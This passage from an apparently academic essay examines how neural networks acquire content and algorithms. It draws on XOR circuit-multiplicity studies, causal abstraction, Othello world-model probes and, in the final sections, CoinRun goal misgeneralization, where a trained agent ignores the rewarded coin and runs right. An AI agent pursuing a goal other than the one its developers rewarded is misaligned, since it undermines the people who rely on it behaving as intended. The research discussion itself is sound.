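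Whether designers' intentions should count depends on what a theory of content is meant to explain. The word "wolf" on a warning sign means *wolf* because people use it that way, and the sign can be wrong. A network's output can get its meaning from people in the same way. But a theory of how anything comes to have content in the first place cannot rely on designers' intentions, because intentions already have content.

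Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that an AI system's content depends on its environmental and social setting, not on the details of its computation. Their main example is an imaginary network called SmartCredit, whose output of 550 is a customer's credit score. They point out that the same initial program, trained on other data, could have judged people's political affiliations. That training would have produced different weights, so unlike the wolf and snow case, the comparison does not hold the computation fixed.

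The teams' words would not change what the networks steered towards, just as Nora and Twin Nora reach for the same mark. If each network controlled a robot that approached whatever produced an output of 1, both robots would head for the empty snowfield, and only the wolf team would call this a fault. A game agent's target is uncertain in the same way if the coin it was trained to fetch was always at the right-hand end of the level.

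### Copying the weights

A developer can train a network once and copy its weights to thousands of machines. None of the copies has been through training, but each has its weights because the original had them, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence. People also usually make copies because the original worked well. Biological functions pass from parents to offspring in a similar way. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg find a trait's function by tracing its lineage through whatever mechanism of inheritance connects it to earlier traits. Copying a file is such a mechanism, so teleosemantics gives us good reason to say that copies inherit the original's functions and contents.

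The network equivalent of Swampman would be a file that matched a trained network's by chance. A random number generator has one chance in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ of producing a given network with 1,000 16-bit weights. The accidental network would label photographs as well as the trained one, but on a strict historical theory its outputs would represent nothing. Shea's reply to the Swampman case helps only partly here, because a network with frozen weights does not learn from being used. It might still acquire functions if people noticed that it worked and kept or copied it for that reason.

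Butlin's account of goals is less clear about copies. He says that his claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms, and a new copy is an implementation that has never been trained. He also holds that a system with frozen weights can still be an agent, because past learning explains what it does. Past learning also explains what a copy does, so it seems reasonable to say that the copy has the same goal as the original. But DQN's learning helps explain what the mimic does too, because the mimic was trained on DQN's moves. Butlin could answer that copying a file preserves the weights that rewards shaped, while imitation produces new weights through training that doesn't depend on the consequences of the mimic's moves. That answer is weaker if imitation produces the same weights.

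Functions can also change after copying. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings used for flying, but they no longer have that function. Suppose a ski resort gets a copy of the wolf team's file and uses it to check which slopes have snow. If training history determines content, the copy's output means the same as the original's until someone trains the copy further. On the deployment account, the copy's output means *snow* as soon as the resort starts using it, while the original is still used to warn shepherds about wolves.

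## Small networks that fit thousands of circuit descriptions

Fodor's chess program, Shagrir's gates and Marr's theory of vision all come with a description of what the system computes. Training a network sets its weights but doesn't supply such a description, so researchers have to work out which algorithm, if any, the network has learned. They can read every weight, record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, so if studying the inside of a system can ever reveal its algorithm, it should do so here.

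Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network has to build XOR from simpler steps, which it can do in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true. An explanation has to give both the algorithm and the place in the network where each step happens.

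### Finding the circuit first

One strategy is to first find a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that can perform the task alone, and then interpret its parts. For every possible circuit in the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside the circuit and ran what was left on the XOR data. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, which they called perfect.

They then looked for logic gates in each circuit, working forward layer by layer. For each unit, they listed the activations that the input combinations produced and looked for a cut-off that separated 0s from 1s. If the resulting 0s and 1s matched a logic gate's truth table, the unit could count as that gate. A complete reading assigns a gate to every unit in the circuit. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 complete readings each, or 45,543 in total.

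A second XOR network of the same size shows where the extra readings come from. One of its circuits has 24 readings, and its first hidden unit has two possible cut-offs:

| Inputs | Unit's activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The unit computes NAND with the lower cut-off and NOR with the higher one. This is the same ambiguity as in Shagrir's gate with three voltage ranges, where the middle range could count as 0 or as 1. In 12 of the 24 readings, this unit computes NAND and its neighbour computes NOR, and in the other 12 the functions are swapped. The later units can produce XOR either way, since XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0.

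These counts leave out the simple gate's ambiguity, which came from swapping 0 and 1. Méloux and colleagues always called the higher activations 1 to avoid counting one reading twice under different labels. Ma and Kanai (2026) make a similar distinction when discussing consciousness in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They treat labels as arbitrary but hold that any division of a system's states has to fit how the system responds to interventions.

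These numbers still need careful handling, because a perfect circuit would be enough on its own, but the full network may not rely on it. Being able to fly on either of two engines doesn't make it unclear how an aircraft works. Some of the ambiguity in the readings also comes from looking only for two-valued gates. The unit in the table has three levels of activation, which roughly correspond to the number of inputs that are 1. With a three-valued description, we would not have to choose between NAND and NOR, just as Coelho Mollo's three-valued table removes the need to choose between AND and OR.

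### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. It relies on causal abstraction, which tests whether matching interventions on an algorithm and a network have matching effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of things and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. For example, the answer is yes for two squares next to two smiling faces, and also for a square and a circle next to a smile and a frown. The answer is no for two squares next to a smile and a frown.

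A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. *P* is 1 if the first pair matches, *Q* is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if *P* = *Q*. Now take a small network, a simplified version of theirs, whose four inputs are each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃),

and it answers yes if *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *h*₃ + *h*₄. We can map *P* to the first two hidden units, so that *P* is 1 when both are 0, and map *Q* to the other two in the same way.

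To test the map, we run a base input and a source input, then copy one intermediate result from the source run into the base run. Let the base be 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source 1, 0, 0, 0. In the algorithm, the base gives *P* = 1 and *Q* = 0, so the answer is no. Copying *P* = 0 from the source makes *P* equal to *Q* and changes the answer to yes. In the network, the base gives hidden activations 0, 0, 0, 1, and the answer is again no. Copying *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source changes the activations to 1, 0, 0, 1. The two sums are now equal, so the network's answer also changes to yes.

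Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and the answers match in all of them, so the accuracy for *P* is 100%. If we map *P* to *h*₁ alone, the answers match in only 168 combinations, or 66%. One reason is that *h*₁ stays at 0 when the first pair is 0, 1, even though those two values differ.

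Méloux and colleagues used this measure on their main XOR network. They tried every way of assigning the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms to groups of units. They found 159 assignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So even experiments on the network's internal states did not single out one algorithm or one location.

The test does rule out a great deal, however. Of the 56 formulas for XOR tried on the second network, only four fitted. These four are very similar, since they all work by checking whether both inputs are 1 and whether both are 0. Two of them use the same units and differ only in whether a unit's value stands for a condition or its opposite, and the other two repeat a check unnecessarily.

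### Larger networks and more demanding tasks

Méloux and colleagues found that enlarging a network without making its task harder increases the number of explanations that fit it. They trained many networks at each size, with hidden layers ranging from two units each to five. From the smallest size to the largest, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks in which they found no explanation. They are also lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that omitted at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment.

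Harder tasks reduced the number of explanations. When networks with three units per layer had to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell with each additional gate up to four, and then levelled off. It probably fell because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare units. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so each explanation can be tested on only a few cases.

Méloux and colleagues then trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. They could not search the whole network, so they searched the small layers at the end and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

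Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but do the same thing in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different ones must have almost the same effect on the output, and a small difference in effect does not change the answer when one option scores far above the rest. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), researchers varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a model and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. Someone who picks one of these circuits at random may therefore mispredict what the model will do.

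Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran an exhaustive search on a smaller scale. The questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually switched the model's preferred answer from the final one to the intermediate one, for example from Paris to France. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the switch for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. This happened mostly when the model only weakly preferred the right answer.

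Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that neurons can affect an answer without carrying information about the question. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the activations they had on other capital questions made almost no difference. The answer depended on a signal that was nearly the same for every country. Yavuz's experiments are small, with at most 11 questions per model, but this one shows that a researcher can't conclude that neurons represent the correct capital just because setting them to zero changes the answer.

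### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Méloux and colleagues assigned each step to particular units, but trained networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose one unit's activation is *p* + *q* and another's is *p* − *q*. Neither equals *p*, but half their sum does. To replace *p* without disturbing *q*, we can calculate *p* and *q* from the two activations, change *p*, and convert back. Distributed alignment search looks for such mixtures automatically by adjusting a rotation of a layer's activations until swapping the rotated values changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues say that, in a network trained on the matching task, researchers could not find *P* and *Q* in groups of single units but found them after a rotation. The method is still used, for instance in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

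The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a map to be a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a device that shows what more permissive maps allow. One component checks whether the first pair matches. Another calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No component checks the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the two components have the same value, so a map that compares them can recover *Q*. Under this map, the device counts as running the algorithm with *P* and *Q*, although many people would say it uses a different method.

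Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this goes. If maps can be as complicated as we like, provided they are reversible, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as all finite texts can.
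- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the correct answers when nobody intervenes.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the pattern and calculate the algorithm's variables from that input. After a swap, the map can set the activations to values that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm. The map therefore carries out the steps that the explanation attributes to the network.

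The researchers also tried to learn such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Ana and Ben found a coin and that Ben gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Ana. They tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a complex non-linear map, the algorithm fitted the models perfectly even before training, when their weights were random and they could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because they do not meet its last assumption. On the matching task, the maps reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

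There are limits to what the maps can learn in practice. For one matching-task algorithm, which stores the first item as its intermediate step, accuracy stayed near 50% even with the non-linear maps, apparently because these were still too simple. The perfect scores on the names task depended on training and testing the map with the same names, and accuracy was low on new ones.

Putnam and Searle claimed that almost anything implements any program. A common reply is that implementation also requires the right causes and effects. Interchange interventions test for these, so the theorem shows that the reply is not enough by itself. The theorem also matters for content, because Geiger and colleagues think an intermediate state often gets its content from its role in the algorithm. On this view, a state playing the part of *P* represents that the first pair matches. If every algorithm fits a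 network, the network's states can play every such role, and it would represent far too much.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps (including rotations), which most researchers already use. The practical justification is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of activations, so the next layer can easily use a variable that is itself a weighted sum. In the experiments on Pythia, linear maps fitted the algorithm well only once the largest model had learned the task, as they should if the fit is to test what the model has learned.

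Using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which is sometimes false. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a direction and its position in a sequence as a length, which linear maps cannot separate. They knew of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that is stored non-linearly, but a search with linear maps would be unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues add that linear maps sometimes did better on the names task than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps can supply part of the solution.

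Failures are also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carried digit in addition, using rotations in two versions of a model. Swapping the part meant to hold the carry gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version and 12.5% in the other. The carry might be stored non-linearly or somewhere else, or the models might not use one. Such results at least show that linear maps do not fit everything.

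Requiring maps to be linear also doesn't rule out the XOR network's multiple explanations. Assigning a step to particular units is already a very simple linear map, and 159 such assignments passed.

### Accounting for the rest of the network

An explanation usually leaves out most of a network, which implies that the omitted parts don't matter. Méloux and colleagues suggested in 2025 that researchers should have to test this. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tried the idea by comparing more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas, a logic circuit and an old microprocessor. In six experiments designed to expose particular faults, interchange-intervention accuracy detected the fault in two, partly because it checks only the final output and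 can miss mistakes in the intermediate steps. Only the scores that also disturbed the parts an explanation leaves out detected the fault in all six.

This requirement would probably remove many of the 85 XOR circuits, since some must omit units that affect the full network's output. But it also requires more complete explanations, which are longer and harder to find in a large model. Thirty interventions were enough for most of the systems, but rarer faults take more to detect, and catching an explanation that fails on one input in a million could take millions of tests. The researchers also acknowledge that someone could still pass with a map contrived for the purpose. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is, unless the map also assigns it to a separate part.

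### Judging explanations by new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementation. If an algorithm fits a network under some map, however complicated, then we can in principle use the map to control the network, and they think this is enough for the network to implement the algorithm. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation of the network. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't examined. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by using *P* and *Q*, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down.

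By this standard, the map that failed on new names was a poor explanation, even though it scored perfectly on familiar ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would perform well on altered tasks. One task asked whether a price lay between two numbers, and the alteration was a change of currency.

It is hard to decide which new cases should count. An explanation may predict a model's answers in other currencies but not in other languages, so whether it is good depends on what someone wants to predict. A claim about a network's algorithm then depends partly on the researcher's interests, much as Egan thinks content does. The standard is also little help when there are no new cases. The XOR network has been tested on all four of its inputs, and the rival explanations agree on every one.

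### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps a network does not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to correct a network's mistakes can use whichever explanation makes that easier.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. They hold that a network's own internal steps explain its behaviour and that researchers are trying to extract this explanation. They call a proposed explanation faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network and its intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer. This rules out algorithms that produce the same outputs through different steps. But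 comparing a step such as "*P* = 1" with a list of activations requires a map between them, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

Accepting several explanations of a network is harmless when they agree about everything it could do. If they disagree about some new input, accepting them all gives up a prediction that an experiment could check. For example, two explanations of a robot's controller might give it different targets that have always been in the same place, and an operator needs to know which target the robot will approach when the two are apart. No such experiment remains for the XOR network, because its weights and all four outputs are known. If its first hidden unit computes NAND rather than NOR, something other than an unmeasured fact about the network has to make that true.

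## A network that tracks the state of an Othello board

Researchers can test a network trained on a board game in many more cases than they could the XOR network, because most games soon reach positions the network has not seen before. The best-known example, from 2022, uses Othello.

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A new disc must trap a straight run of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs. If C4 is black, D4 and E4 are white and F4 is empty, Black can play F4 and turn D4 and E4 black. The player with more discs at the end wins. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some computation.

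In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next move in an Othello game from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, one for every square except the central four, which hold discs at the start. A4 was item 4 in the vocabulary, and H6 was item 58. The network's input never included the rules or a board. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random.

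The network trained on random games made an illegal move its first choice only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorising games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

### Reading the board from the activations

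Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations in one layer. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while their non-linear probes had an extra layer of units. The table gives the share of squares that each kind of probe got wrong in the layer where it did best.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Random-game network |
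|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

On the random-game network, the non-linear probe made about one mistake per board and the linear probe about 13. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns, a non-linear probe might itself be computing the board state. The untrained network provides a partial check. Its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the non-linear probe did hardly better on it than the linear one. Still, the trained network might have computed most of the board state, with the probe computing only the last step.

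Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, identified that last step. They trained linear probes on the same network but replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black and white. A "mine" disc is black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a disc's colour is the XOR of ownership and turn, which a non-linear probe can compute but a weighted sum of the two cannot.

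*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules make "mine" and "yours" the more natural categories, since the legality of a move depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. Linear probes for these categories worked even on a network with a single layer.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified its disc as the other colour. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors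 from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 test positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding one fixed direction to the activations in each layer. Changing a square from "yours" to "mine" this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and changing it to "empty" left 0.02. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is less of a concern for an intervention this simple, because their construction needs maps complicated enough to carry out the algorithm themselves.

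According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the usual account is that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found this account incomplete. They compared the earliest layer from which they could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer that gave the right moves. From about the thirtieth move, the right moves were sometimes available at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move by then, so a shortcut may often be enough. But altering the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

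### Whether the network's board can be wrong

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. To test whether the system uses it, a researcher removes the information, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way.

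In Harding's hypothetical example of misrepresentation, BERT, an early language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher could change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other information alone, and see whether the model now accepts the sentence.

Li and colleagues mostly changed the network's internal state from representing a correct board to representing a false one. The network then predicted moves that would have been legal on the false board, as we would expect if its states can misrepresent the board. A direct test could start with the illegal moves that the championship network predicts. Suppose it predicts F4 for Black when the only disc next to F4 is a black one on E4, and the probe reads E4 as white. If correcting E4 in the network's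 internal state stops it from predicting F4, the network had misrepresented that square. If it still predicts F4, the fault may lie in a later step or in the probe.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar list of conditions but leaves out misrepresentation. Yetman also objects to tying representation to success, because someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. Harding's test can allow for this, because correcting the map helps only if the map was wrong.

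None of these tests determines what the states are about. Harding takes the task as given to avoid the question of whether a model's states represent the world independently of how people interpret them. If the task is to predict legal Othello moves, a state can be wrong about E4, but this doesn't explain what makes the state about a square called E4.

### The same moves without a board

A game could be played with 64 two-coloured cards, labelled A1 to H8, and a rulebook containing 38 ordered lists of labels. The lists match the rows, columns and diagonals of an Othello board, except the diagonals too short for a capture. Four cards start on the table. A player adds a card with their own colour facing up, and it must trap a run of the opponent's cards between itself and another of the player's cards on one of the lists. The player then turns over the trapped cards. The cards can lie anywhere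 on the table.

Every record of an Othello game is also a record of a legal card game. So two networks, one supposedly learning Othello and the other the card game, could end up identical, like the wolf and snow teams' networks. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), part of what links the network to Othello is a convention that maps each token to a square. But people supply that convention, and the network receives only the tokens.

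The probes do not help settle whether the network represents discs or cards, because Li and colleagues worked out the correct answers by replaying the moves in a program. The probes directly show a correlation with a computed position, which describes the cards as well as the discs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use these probes as a case study to argue that language models carry information about the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to discovering a grid of two sorts of seeds that matches your own game of Othello. We naturally take the seeds to stand for discs, but that story already includes a physical board, and the probes were not tested against one.

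The network's predictions fitted positions that no legal game can reach at least as well as they fitted ordinary ones. This makes it less convincing that the network represents only patterns in lists of moves, rather than squares or cards. If it did, the state for "E4 is white" would just mean that the moves so far belong to a certain class of lists. But no list of legal moves leads to the unreachable positions, so the altered states would have no class to stand for. The network seems instead to combine information about 64 separate items, using a rule that also covers combinations no game produces. The board and the cards both have this structure, so the result doesn't show which of them the network represents.

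### Structural resemblance and Newman's objection

If content comes from structural resemblance, the network's states could represent a board the way a street map represents a city, with relations among their parts that match those among the parts of the board. The Othello network provides some evidence of such a match. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes for the 64 squares as points and joined neighbouring squares, the result looked more like a grid for the trained networks than for an untrained one.

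The mathematician Max Newman raised the usual objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Any 64 people on a train can be paired with the 64 squares of the board. If we call two people "linked" when their squares are neighbours, and call a person "dark" when the disc on their square is black, then the network's states mirror the passengers as accurately as they mirror the board.

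The same method works for any collection of the right size. Let *R* be a relation among the members of a set *A*, and let *f* pair them one to one with the members of another set *B*. Define a relation *S* that holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when *R* holds between *a* and *b*. Then *f* preserves the structure by definition, so *B* only needs to have as many members as *A* to resemble it under *some* relation.

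*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that resemblance stops being trivial once we specify the relations. It compares words' nearest neighbours in a language model with their nearest neighbours in recordings of brain activity, and these could easily have failed to match. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that a language model has a fixed measure of similarity between its vectors, and that the relations must be recognisable, such as distance in space or time. Fixing the measure restricts only the network's side of the comparison, while Newman invented relations on the other side. The requirement that relations be recognisable therefore excludes the train passengers. It does not exclude the card game, because its players really do follow the order of the printed lists.

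Resemblance also doesn't determine which square is which. If we swap the letter and number in every move, so that C5 becomes E3 and D6 becomes F4, we reflect the board in a diagonal, so every legal Othello game becomes another legal game. We can therefore read the token for C5 as naming E3, provided that we reread all the others in the same way. Reflecting the board in the other diagonal or rotating it by 180 degrees also works, so there are at least four ways to read the network as a board.

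Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, claim stronger evidence that such networks identify the right positions on a board. They trained seven language models on Othello moves. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, though the error rate was 2.8% to 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. They then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs they tested. This suggests that different models learn similar structures, but the comparison did not include a board, so the same models would match just as well if the records had come from the card game.

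Søgaard also appeals to Nicholas Shea's restriction that a resemblance counts only if the system can exploit it. The system has to be sensitive to the relations among its states, and the matching relations in the world have to matter to what it does. For this network, the relations that matter are those that determined the next token in training. These were lines of squares if the training records came from Othello, or lists in a rulebook if they came from the card game. So we can get an answer from Shea's restriction only if we know where the records came from.

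### Where the records came from

The championship games came from two websites that collect them. The games record the squares that players chose on a board. This causal link connects the token for E3 with that square rather than with the card or the reflected square. Some philosophers think that language models can inherit the reference of words in this way, much as a person's name keeps its reference when it passes from one speaker to another. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that historical and causal relations can connect the states of some text-only models to the world, at least in limited domains.

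The causal link is weaker for the random-game network, whose records came from a program. The programmers had Othello in mind, but the program would have produced the same records if they had been thinking of a card game. If their intentions count, the network is about Othello in the same way as a made-up game in a textbook. Otherwise, its states seem to represent only the structure that the two games share. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the causal link, because probes recover the board state far more accurately from the random-game network than from the championship one.

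Søgaard objects that causal links are too easy to acquire. A model that had learned only that full stops often come before capital letters would have the same causal links to human writers as a good model. Similarly, an Othello network that had learned only which openings are popular would have the same links to real games as one that tracks the board. These links therefore cannot show that a network tracks the board, so we still need probes and interventions for that.

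Søgaard also finds it absurd that, of two identical models, one could understand language while the other did not. But it is less strange for identical models to differ in subject matter than in understanding. Two identical score sheets can record different matches if the players happened to make the same moves. The Othello and card-game networks would predict moves equally well and differ only in what their states stood for. The most plausible answer combines both kinds of evidence, as Søgaard's own theory does. Probes and interventions show that the championship network keeps track of 64 items, and those items are squares because the network's training records came from Othello games.

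### Whose discs count as "mine"

The network predicts the moves of both players, and "mine" and "yours" change places after every move, so the label "mine" does not mean that the network is playing for one side.

Li and colleagues also measured how much changing each square affected the probability of a predicted move. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned from players who were thinking about strategy. The researchers suggest that an experienced Othello player could guess the random-game network's goal from these patterns alone.

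Such a guess could easily be wrong for the championship network. It learned to predict the moves of people who were trying to win, so it would be sensitive to strategic features of the board whether it aimed to win or only to match the players. These aims would lead to different moves if strong players shared a bad habit. A network that aimed to match the players would copy the habit, while one that aimed to win would avoid it if it could tell that the move was bad.

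## A game agent trained to fetch a coin: what its behaviour leaves open

The Othello network only predicted other people's moves, so it may have had no aim in the game. A reinforcement-learning agent acts, and its developers reward it for certain results. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such an agent's goal can still differ from what earned the reward. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin.

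The agent was a neural network that received only the pixels on the screen. It started each level on the left. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The terrain and enemies varied, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agent could reach the coin reliably, they put it in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

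An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can mislead. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may only show that it was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

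Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents miss the coin much less often, and doing it in more levels helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. So these networks could learn to go for the coin, but the original levels didn't require it.

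### Which goals the tests could separate

In the original levels, going for the coin, going for the end wall and going right all produced the same behaviour and reward. Moving the coin distinguished going for the coin from the other two. To distinguish going for the wall from going right, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall.

| Proposed goal | Original levels | Coin moved | End wall made passable |
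|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the right end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the right end | Goes to the right end | Stops at the wall |
| Go right | Goes to the right end | Goes to the right end | Goes through the wall |
| **What the agent did** | Went to the right end | Usually went to the right end | Went through all 114 times |

Of the goals in the table, going right fits the agent's behaviour best, but some goals not in the table fit equally well. The agent might be trying to get away from its starting point, which was always on the left. Starting it at the right-hand end would test this. Alternatively, the agent might have no goal and only follow a rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way".

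It is harder to rule out that the agent wants the coin but wrongly expects it to be on the right. Such an agent might run past a coin it failed to recognise, and would keep going beyond the wall because it had not found one yet. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. But if the agent wants the coin and expects it on the right, its goal is correct and its ability to find coins has failed. The 2% result fits both descriptions, since the extra levels could have changed what the agent wants or corrected what it expects.

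In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did. This doesn't show whether its goal was anything yellow, or a yellow line for which the gem was the closest substitute. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this problem for goals in general. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain number of minutes. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether researchers study behaviour or internal states. The tennis example does not support so strong a conclusion. Tests could distinguish the two goals, though they may be hard to arrange, because the player would play differently depending on the goal when finishing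 quickly meant risking the match.

### Maximising a reward or minimising its opposite

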